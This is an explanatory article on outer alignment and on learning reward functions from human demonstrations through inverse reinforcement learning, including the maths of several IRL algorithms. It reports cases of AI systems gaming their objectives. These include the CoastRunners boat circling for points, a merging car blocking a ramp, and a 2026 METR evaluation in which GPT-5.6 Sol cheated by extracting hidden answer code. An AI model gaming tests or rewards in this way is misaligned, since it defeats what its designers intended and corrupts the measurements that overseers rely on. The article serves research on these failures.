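# Outer alignment and learning objectives from demonstrations

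## The gap between intended and specified objectives, and the proposal to learn from demonstrations

Outer alignment is agreement between the objective that engineers use to train a machine and the objective they intend. The two can easily differ because a training procedure needs its objective as a formula or a program, and people have never put most of what they want into that form. One proposal, which goes back to papers by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, is to infer the objective from human behaviour. People do the task themselves, and a method called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses records of their behaviour, called demonstrations, to infer what they were trying to achieve. It is an open question whether demonstrations can replace a written objective or only improve on one, and what has to be true of the people and the machine in either case.

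### Rewards, policies and a drive across town

IRL inverts ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In driving, for example, the state at each moment includes the car's position and speed, the vehicles around it, and the colour of the next traffic light. The driver takes an action, such as braking or changing lane, and a new state follows, partly by chance, since other drivers are unpredictable. A reward function gives a number to each step. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the reward function together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of such a task. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

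The value of a policy π under a reward function R is the total reward it collects on average:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s₀, s₁, … are the successive states, a₀, a₁, … are the actions, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high J, and the designer's wishes affect this search only through R.

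Suppose a designer awards a self-driving car one point per kilometre and subtracts three for a collision. On a ten-kilometre trip (with γ = 1), a car that crashes halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a car that never leaves its parking space earns 0, so the reward function ranks crashing above staying parked. The designer's intended objective was a safe, prompt and legal journey. The reward function is a proxy reward, which stands in for that objective and may differ from it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a machine earns a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Specification gaming is the broader term. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applies it to any agent that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and reserves "reward hacking" for exploits of a reward or measuring mechanism.

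### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for two parts of the alignment problem. Training selects among possible systems by some criterion, which in reinforcement learning is normally the expected total reward. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between that criterion and the programmers' intended goal. Training may also happen to produce a neural network with a goal of its own, meaning that it searches through possible plans and ranks them by an internal objective. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between this internal objective and the training criterion.

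A perfect reward function does not solve the inner alignment problem, because the reward function acts only during training. Afterwards, the network's actions depend on what it learned in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns 1 point for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may head competently for the red objects, even though the reward was specified correctly.

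*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) had already described a wider version of this problem, which it calls the reward-result gap. This is the difference between the reward function an agent trains on and the one it seems to be optimising, meaning the one a perfect IRL method would recover from its finished policy. IRL here takes the machine's behaviour as its input, whereas the proposal to learn from demonstrations applies it to people's behaviour. A misaligned internal goal can cause the gap, but so can more mundane problems, such as rewards that come too rarely to learn from, too little exploration, or training that stalls early.

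Hubinger and colleagues allow that engineers might avoid the inner problem by preventing networks from developing internal searches. According to the outer alignment entry on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, a system can have inner and outer alignment failures at once, and even experienced researchers often cannot tell which failure they are looking at.

### A boat race and a software test

The best-known example of a faulty reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal. Instead, the agent found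 an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This is a fairly pure outer alignment failure. The agent maximised the reward its designers had specified, and scored more points than it could have by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) attributes this to reward shaping, which means giving extra rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. The targets lay along the track, so hitting them usually went with racing, but rewarding the hits changed which policy earned the most points.

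A similar gap appeared in June 2026 in a test of a far more capable system. METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, set out to measure OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite had over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. Such a test produces a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR classes an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

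METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours. Discarding the disputed attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The figures concern a test score, so they do not show what reward OpenAI used in training or whether a bad reward caused the cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the exploitation of flawed tasks in deployment as a separate subject from the exploitation of rewards in training, though it adds that the first may often arise from the second. METR also thinks that its own prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. The case still closely resembles the boat race, because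 in both an automatic score replaced a person's judgement of whether the task had been done as intended. In this test, the choice between the automatic score and human judgement changed the result by a factor of more than twenty.

### Why a better reward is hard to write

Repairing the formula, for instance by rewarding only finishing the race, removes just the fault that somebody noticed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the remaining problem with a robot that must move a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can subtract points for knocking it over, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and the list of possible harms has no natural end. The designer wanted the robot to move the box subject to common-sense constraints,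 but nobody wrote those constraints down.

Driving has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists many things to consider: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. It notes that the right weights differ between regions and between stakeholders. If the reward leaves out the passengers' experience, nothing in it discourages violent acceleration.

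Optimisation worsens the harm from leaving something out of an objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose reward includes only some of them, with limited resources shared among them all. In one example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the resource limit is that the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. A machine that optimises only revenue and engagement brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a utility of about 14.

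That outcome follows from a general result. As long as an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it a little, which frees some of the shared resource, and use that to raise an attribute that the reward does mention. So if the optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, under two conditions. Roughly, the feasible states above any given level of human utility must form a bounded set, and the neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. But in the same model, a person who can revise the proxy at intervals may gain overall.

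Even a reward that includes everything relevant needs the right weights, which are hard to choose by intuition. If the collision penalty in the ten-kilometre drive rises from 3 points to 20, the crash earns −15, the parked car 0 and the completed trip 10, which is the correct order. But the car needs to complete only 60 percent of its trips to match the score for staying parked, so a policy that crashes on nearly four trips in ten still scores better than not driving. Knox and colleagues checked both the order and the break-even point for nine reward functions from published research on autonomous driving. Seven gave the halfway crash a higher total than staying parked. To break even, none of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17, although one came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

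Designers may also reward a means as though it were an end, as they did with the targets in CoastRunners. Knox and colleagues found clear examples in 13 of 19 publications. Some rewarded keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes, which would discourage a driver from giving room to an erratic pedestrian. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which the proxy includes a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal. Even then, the policy with the highest average reward can be to stay at that goal indefinitely and never go on to the real one.

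Some of these faults appear only when the optimiser is strong enough. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments and trained agents of increasing capability on them. In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The intended objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many vehicles already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp waiting. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly as capability increased. The proxy did no such harm in the other four cases, so a flawed reward does not guarantee a bad result. With a flawed reward, though, good behaviour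 from a weak agent is little evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a strict test of whether a proxy is close enough to the intended objective to be safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a householder values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. This proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the householder prefers the two rooms. Rewarding the robot equally for the attic and the bedroom is safe by this test if the robot can only clean each room or leave it.

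If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, almost no proxy is safe. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. For two different reward functions, some small change in these frequencies will raise the value under one and lower it under the other. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function treats all policies alike, which makes it useless. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is clearly too restrictive, and that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for how low the true reward must fall. The objection seems right for engineering purposes, since a proxy that could mislead some conceivable agent may work well for an actual one. But the designer then needs to know how far the agent will optimize the proxy,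 which Pan and colleagues found hard to predict.

Another obstacle is that people often know what they want but cannot say it. Leike and colleagues describe users as having only an "implicit understanding" of the task objective, and suggest that some intentions have no simple, crisp formalisation, so a machine would have to learn them. An experienced driver, for example, knows when to let another car in but would struggle to say how many seconds of delay that is worth. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to score trips consistently, though it is sometimes easy to say which of two trips was better. Among the designers they consulted, all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

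Better tools can help people write rewards by hand. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a study in which people wrote rewards for a simulated lunar lander with the help of a measure of how well a reward's rankings match human preferences. The resulting policies succeeded more often, and participants rated their mental workload 30 percent lower. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) likewise uses people's answers to preference questions to narrow down a reward's weights. Both methods improve hand-written rewards by using evidence about what people want that comes from outside the formula, which is already a step towards learning the reward.

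*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with commercial contracts, which routinely fail to cover every contingency because drafting is costly and the future is unknown. On this view, designers usually can't specify a reward perfectly, so they should plan for a lasting difference between the reward they write and the one they intend.

### The argument for demonstrations

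OpenAI suggested that an algorithm that learned from human players of CoastRunners, the boat-racing game, would try to finish the course, because nearly everyone who plays the game tries to. This would be imitation, in which the machine copies what people do, and OpenAI did not report testing it. IRL looks for the reward function that explains what people do, which the machine can then optimise in its own way. A machine that follows demonstrated behaviour will not usually do much better than the people who supplied it, as Leike and colleagues point out, but a machine with the right reward could.

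Stated in full, the case for using demonstrations in place of a written objective has four premises:

- Identification: a person's behaviour narrows down the reward function enough to act on.
- Behavioural model: the link from a person's reward function to the person's actions is known well enough to reason backwards along it.
- Transfer: a reward function inferred in one set of situations remains correct in new ones.
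- Optimisation: a machine that optimises the inferred reward does what the person wants.

If all four premises hold, nobody has to write the objective down. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and a drive across town can illustrate each failure.

A driver who always stops at amber may care about safety, obeying the law, or avoiding a fine. The identification premise requires either that the evidence distinguishes these motives or that the difference never matters. It also assumes that there is a single reward function to find, which *Expectation Alignment* (2024) disputes. People write rewards based on beliefs about what the machine can do and how it will respond, and those beliefs may be wrong. There may then be no reward function that satisfies the person's expectations both under those beliefs and in the machine's actual circumstances. The argument concerns written rewards,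 but the same problem could arise when a demonstrator misjudges the learner.

If the driver misses an exit and takes a longer route, an observer who knows that people get distracted will attribute this to error, but a method that assumes flawless driving must conclude that the driver prefers the longer route. Every inference from actions to aims relies on a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do, and the demonstrations do not supply that model.

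The promise of this proposal depends mostly on the transfer premise, since a reward that was good only for the demonstrated situations would offer little beyond copying. OpenAI's post gives a relevant warning about rewards extrapolated from many similar games. An agent that has learned from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty may conclude the same in a setting where leaving the road is a disaster. Demonstrations also don't show how to handle temptations that never arose. A thousand recorded solutions to programming tasks would show honest work, but might not include one programmer who noticed an exploit in the test and left it alone.

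An inferred reward is still a proxy, so optimising it can go wrong in all the ways that optimising a written proxy can. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 experiment on Atari video games in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model learned from human feedback and trained a new agent on it. The reward assigned by the model kept rising while the agent's actual game score plummeted. Even if the inferred reward were exactly right, the reward-result gap would remain, because the machine might learn to pursue something else. The proposal's premise therefore includes inner alignment, which human demonstrations alone cannot secure, however many there are.

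### Replacing the specification or reducing its errors

Leike and colleagues give a construction that shows what it would take for demonstrations to specify intended behaviour directly, with no formula in between. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended, where a history is a complete record of what the agent saw and did. If H is not empty, there is a reward function under which the best policy always produces behaviour from H. This function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. A correct reward function therefore exists in principle, but using it would require a test that sorts every possible history into acceptable and unacceptable, including histories unlike anything a person has experienced.

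Demonstrations supply a finite number of examples of what people did, which only partly overlaps with what they intend. A designer has to choose a rule for extending these examples to other cases. In IRL, the designer decides what the record contains (a log of speeds and positions doesn't show whether a passenger was frightened), which reward functions are candidates, and which behavioural model connects rewards to actions. These choices are also a specification. They may be easier to get right than a table of penalties for a self-driving car, because one model of how people act could work for many tasks, but that needs to be shown.

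The strong version of the proposal is that demonstrations replace specification. On this view, the inferred reward is good enough to give to a powerful optimiser without any written objective. This requires all four premises to hold closely in situations that nobody has demonstrated. Skalse and colleagues doubt the strong version. They infer from their theorem that the rewards learned by IRL and similar methods are "perhaps best viewed as auxiliaries to policy learning", though they concede that their deliberately strict definitions weaken this conclusion.

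The weak claim is that demonstrations reduce the error. This error is naturally measured by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy would. The claim holds for a task if the inferred reward leads to less regret than the reward a competent designer would have written, so the four premises need to hold only roughly. It very probably holds for CoastRunners, and in autonomous driving an inferred reward would not need to be very good to beat the published rewards that Knox and colleagues examined. The weak claim can still be false, since a method that treats a driver's mistakes as intentional might do worse than a crude formula. It also allows demonstrations to be combined with a written reward, for example by treating that reward as further evidence of what its author wanted.

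## How a reward function is computed from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, uses no reward function. It treats the demonstrations as a list of situations, each paired with the action a person took, and trains a model to predict the action from the situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, the technique used to train programs to label photographs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from the demonstrations, then searches for a policy that scores well on it.

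### Copying the driver

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list two early successes of behavioral cloning: ALVINN, a 1989 neural network for steering a land vehicle, and a 1992 program that learned to fly in a flight simulator.

Its weakness is that a policy's actions decide which situations it meets next. A cloned driver that drifts a little towards the kerb reaches a position that the careful human never occupied. The record contains no example of how to recover from there, so another error becomes more likely. Suppose the clone errs with probability at most ε at each step while it is on familiar ground, and can lose one point at every step from its first error onwards. In a task of T steps, an error at the start can cost T points, an error one step later T − 1 points, and so on. The expected loss is then at most

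ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the task's length. If ε is 0.001, the limit is about 5 points for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for a task of 200. This is a worst case. Where mistakes are easy to undo, the loss grows only in proportion to the length.

A reward function helps because a planner can use it to choose an action in any state, including the states that follow a mistake. The planner must learn the effects of its actions from a model of the environment or by trial and error, whereas basic cloning needs only the demonstrations. IRL also has an advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy, which, according to the McGill slides, is often true in tasks that require planning. For example, a reward for reaching a destination may be a single number at one place on the map, while a policy needs a direction at every junction.

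Abbeel and Ng compared inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with programs that copy the expert's actions in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They used a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square regions. Each region had a 10 percent chance of carrying a reward, and 30 percent of attempted moves failed and were replaced by random ones. The expert followed the best possible policy. One copying program repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than IRL, which approached the expert's performance after only a few. Two other copying programs used a single rule for each region. They learned faster than the first at the start but never reached the expert's level, because one rule per region cannot express the best policy.

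The grid test favored inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because Abbeel and Ng gave it the same 64 regions that defined the true reward, along with a program that solved the grid exactly. IRL had to learn at most 64 numbers, while the cloning method that copied the expert cell by cell needed an action for each of 16,384 cells. Cloning could easily do better in a task with a simple policy and a complicated reward.

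Besides possibly outperforming the demonstrator, IRL may adapt better than cloning when conditions change, though this experiment did not test that. A machine with the right reward can plan a new route when a road closes, while a clone has no basis for doing so.

### Rewards that make the observed policy optimal

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) uses the strictest behavioural model, in which the demonstrator always takes the best available action. It characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then derives three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the three need the entire policy, meaning the demonstrator's action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) restates the basic method in a form that standard software can solve.

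Let r be a list with one reward for each state. Let P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the person acts as observed, and let Pₐ be the same table when the person takes action a instead. The list v gives the value of each state, which is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

v = r + γP*v, so v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r

Here I is the identity matrix. If the observed actions are optimal, no alternative can lead to better states on average. P*v must therefore be at least as large as Pₐv in every state, for every action a. Substituting for v gives the condition

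(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹r ≥ 0

The analyst knows everything in this expression except r, so it is a set of linear inequalities in r, one for each pair of state and alternative action.

Many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. A reward that is the same in every state always does, because it makes every policy optimal. To narrow the choice, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that give the observed action a large margin over the next-best action, summed over all states, and rewards that are zero in most states. The second preference is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, where the analyst chooses λ. The analyst also caps the size of any reward, because otherwise the margin could grow without limit.

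Suppose a driver on a two-lane road can pick either lane at each step and always picks the right. The inequalities then require only that the right lane's reward be at least as high as the left's. The total margin is twice the difference between the two rewards. If λ is less than 2, the method gives the right lane the maximum reward and the left lane the negative of that. If λ is more than 2, both rewards are zero. The analyst's settings therefore determine everything about the rewards except which lane ranks higher, which comes from the driver's behaviour.

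The method can still do well with good data. Zhu and colleagues gave it the optimal action in every cell of a 16 by 16 grid. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true reward, where 1 means the two are proportional and a random reward would score about 0. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the demonstrated action in 94 percent of cells. The inequalities require the demonstrated action to be at least tied for best in every cell, so the mismatches were presumably ties or near-ties.

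Human demonstrations are often inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues warn that when a demonstrator switches between conflicting goals, the method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. This is because often the only rewards that make all the demonstrated actions optimal are the same in every state, and the penalty favours zero among them. They therefore split the record at each change of goal and infer a separate reward for each part, but in their example they told the method when the goal changed.

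### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng set a more modest target. They wanted a policy that would perform about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward function, whether or not anyone could identify that function. They assumed that the reward in a state s is a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k known features, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in. The unknown weights w have absolute values that add up to at most 1. The value of a policy can then be written as

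J(π) = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The list μ(π) contains the policy's expected feature totals, with later steps discounted. Two policies with the same totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are. If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, a standard inequality keeps the rewards within ε as well:

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

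The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature totals by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any policy for the learner and compute its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

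When the algorithm stops, every permitted choice of weights has at least one policy in the collection that comes within ε of the expert. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the machine can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals within ε of the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds and demonstrations. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have m demonstrations, where

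m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ)

The guarantee is very conservative. With 15 features and γ = 0.99, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations for a 95 percent chance of getting within 10 points of the expert, on a scale where total reward runs from −100 to 100. In practice, the algorithm learned five styles of motorway driving from a single two-minute demonstration of each, driven by one of the authors in a simulator. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful style, +0.234 for a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and 0.009 for a style that kept to the middle lane and ignored other traffic. These weights make sense, but the guarantee does not cover them. Nobody had written down a true reward for the five styles, so Abbeel and Ng could judge the results only by watching the driving and comparing feature totals.

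This approach assumes only that the expert tries to maximise a weighted sum of the features. The expert need not succeed, because the guarantee is relative to what the expert achieved. The inequality applies in both directions, so a policy that matches the expert's feature totals cannot earn much more than the expert, even if the expert performed poorly.

The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the expert drove. If a road closes, the expert's feature totals may be unattainable, and choosing the best remaining option would require the true weights. In this respect, feature matching is closer to efficient copying than to a replacement for a written objective. The designer must also list the features, and if the true reward depends on something not listed, the possible shortfall relative to the expert grows with how much of the reward is missing.

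### Boltzmann-rational choice and the quiet road

Most later methods allow for inconsistency by assuming that people choose better options more often, without always choosing the best. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses option a with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b))

where Q(a) is the value of the option, including any later rewards it leads to, and the sum runs over all the options b. Economists call this a logit model. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, describe its long use in transport research, where it can show how much money travellers would give up to save time.

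Suppose a driver regularly chooses between a main road and a quiet one. On some trips the quiet road takes 4 minutes longer, and the driver uses it 75 percent of the time. On others it takes 10 minutes longer, and the driver uses it 25 percent of the time. Let q be the value of quietness and t the cost of each extra minute, and set the value of the main road at zero. If the quiet road takes d extra minutes, its value is q − dt, and the formula puts the odds of choosing it at exp(q − dt) to 1. The driver's choices are 3 to 1 in favour on the shorter detour and 3 to 1 against on the longer one, so

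q − 4t = ln 3
q − 10t = −ln 3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 6t = 2 ln 3, so t is about 0.37 and q is about 2.56. Dividing q by t shows that quietness is worth 7 minutes to this driver, so the model predicts an even split on a trip where the quiet road takes 7 minutes longer.

Neither kind of trip is enough on its own to determine both q and t. With only the 4-minute trips, any value of t fits as long as q equals 4t + ln 3. Quietness is worth about 15 minutes if t is 0.1, and about 5 minutes if t is 1. Both values of t reproduce the 75 percent exactly, but the driver would choose the quiet road on about 62 percent of the 10-minute trips if t were 0.1, and on fewer than 1 percent if t were 1. More 4-minute trips would make the 75 percent more precise, but choosing between these values of t requires trips with a different trade-off.

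The assumption of perfect choice fails on the same data. A driver who always picks the better road would use both roads on the same kind of trip only if they were equal in value. That requires both q = 4t and q = 10t, so q = t = 0, which is the all-zero reward that Zhu and colleagues warn about. The Boltzmann-rational model succeeds because it treats the proportions as evidence of how strongly the driver prefers one road.

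The method therefore relies heavily on its assumption about where the randomness comes from. Many versions include a rationality parameter β, which multiplies every value before the exponential is taken. The driver's choices then determine only the products βq and βt, so strong preferences followed carelessly produce the same choices as mild preferences followed carefully. The exchange rate of 7 minutes can still be recovered, because β cancels when βq is divided by βt.

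The model's predictions also depend on which options the analyst lists. If, on a trip with a 7-minute detour, the analyst lists the main road twice, as two routes that pass a small park on different sides, the model has three equally good options. It then predicts that the driver will take the quiet road a third of the time instead of half, although nothing important has changed. Tran and colleagues explain that routes which share roads are not independent alternatives, and that analysts usually cannot observe which routes a traveller considered. Transport researchers have developed several corrections for the overlap.

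The two observed percentages cannot test the model either, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two percentages strictly between 0 and 100. The 7-minute prediction can test it. A driver who tolerates any delay up to 8 minutes, because work starts at nine, would probably take the quiet road on most of those trips. The penalty per minute would then be the wrong kind of reward, even though it fits the original record perfectly.

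### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this kind of choice to whole sequences of decisions. Many ways of assigning probabilities to routes will match an expert's feature totals. The maximum-entropy principle selects the most spread-out assignment that does so, which adds the least information beyond the data. When actions have certain results, it gives a route τ the probability

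P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where f(τ) lists the route's feature totals, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible routes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A driver who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational about entire routes.

The method looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For N recorded routes, the average log-likelihood is

L(w) = w · f̄ − ln Z(w)

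where f̄ is the average of the recorded feature totals. The slope of ln Z(w) is the average of f over the routes that the model itself predicts, written E_w[f]. The gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the fit, is therefore

∇L(w) = f̄ − E_w[f]

The algorithm raises a feature's weight if the demonstrators encountered more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers it if they encountered less.

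If the quiet-road data contain equal numbers of 4-minute and 10-minute trips, the driver takes the quiet road on half of all trips and spends an average of 2.75 extra minutes per trip. With q and t both starting at zero, the model predicts an even split on every trip, which gives the correct share of quiet journeys but an average of 3.5 extra minutes. The first gradient step therefore raises t and leaves q unchanged. With t above zero, the model predicts too few quiet journeys, so later steps raise q too. The process settles at q = 2.56 and t = 0.37, where both averages match the driver's. L(w) has no other local maximum, so sufficiently small uphill steps approach this answer from any starting point.

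The gradient is zero exactly when the model's feature totals equal the recorded ones. Maximum-entropy IRL therefore has the same performance guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and it also specifies a single set of probabilities. It requires the additional assumption that people deviate from their best option as the exponential rule describes.

Chance complicates the formula. If it weights whole journeys by their reward, a driver who happened to meet green lights looks like someone who chose green lights. The usual remedy is to apply the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the resulting equation for the value of an action a in a state s:

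Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[ln Σ exp(Q(s′, b))]

Here s′ is the next state, the expectation E is over chance, and the sum runs over the actions b available in s′. The logarithm is a softened maximum over the values of those actions. It is at least the highest value and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess at Q converges to its only solution.

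Kang also proves that this model is equivalent to one that economists developed separately. In theirs, people always choose the best option, but each option's value includes a private random amount that the observer cannot see. If these amounts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the two models give the same probabilities for every possible record. A driver's occasional use of the main road could be noise, or it could have a good reason, such as a stop for petrol. An observer cannot tell which from the record of states and actions, though a machine meant to serve the driver should respond differently in each case.

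### Keeping several candidate rewards

The methods so far each return a single answer, even where the evidence leaves several open. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) instead combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. This method, Bayesian IRL, again models behaviour with a Boltzmann-type rule, with a parameter for how reliably the expert picks good actions. In the driver example, suppose the three candidate values of t (0.1, 0.37 and 1), each paired with the q that fits the 4-minute trips, start with equal probability. Four trips of 4 minutes, three of them on the quiet road, leave the probabilities equal because all three candidates fit those trips equally well. Four trips of 10 minutes, one of them on the quiet road, change the probabilities to 23, 72 and 5 percent. A machine with this distribution could detect that it lacked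 evidence after the first four trips, while a machine with one best-fitting reward might not. Bayesian IRL has been hard to use beyond small problems because, in a realistic task, the machine must compare an enormous number of candidates and solve a planning problem to evaluate each one.

### A classifier in place of a written reward

Feature matching can also be described as a classification problem, without mentioning preferences. Abbeel and Ng note that the search for weights in their second step is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to separate the expert's feature totals from the learner's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* develops this idea by describing two programs. One learns to tell the expert from every policy tried so far, and the other looks for a policy that the first will label as the expert's.

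Adversarial methods replace both programs with neural networks, which removes the need for hand-chosen features. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed in 2016, the classifier takes a state-action pair and estimates D(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the expert. The learner acts in the environment and earns a reward, such as ln D(s, a), that is higher for pairs the classifier rates as more likely to be the expert's. The two networks train in alternation, so the classifier keeps improving as the learner becomes harder to distinguish from the expert.

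With equal amounts of data from each side, the best possible classifier is

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π are the shares of discounted time that the expert and the learner spend on each pair. If a certain pair makes up 3 percent of the expert's time and 1 percent of the learner's, D is 0.75 and the learner has a reason to do it more often. When the learner also reaches 3 percent, D falls to 0.5. Kang classes GAIL as occupancy matching, after the name for these shares of time. Matching them exactly would match the total of every feature that anyone could define on states and actions.

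At that point the classifier's output D is 0.5 everywhere, so the learner earns the same reward whatever it does. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no lasting reward function. It is a form of imitation, although practising in the environment helps the learner avoid the accumulating errors of behavioural cloning. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from maximum-entropy IRL, but matching the expert's behaviour doesn't require a theory of why the expert acted that way.

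Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, aims to keep a reward function that works elsewhere. It builds the learner's own policy π into the classifier:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Training adjusts only the f term in the classifier. When the learner has matched the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, f must equal ln π(a | s), so the classifier still contains information about the expert's choices. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, ln π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the softened value of the state, ln Σ exp(Q(s, b)). This difference measures how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and it combines the immediate reward with the rewards that follow. If a planner used it as a reward in a new city, its routes would still depend on the old city's roads.

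Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

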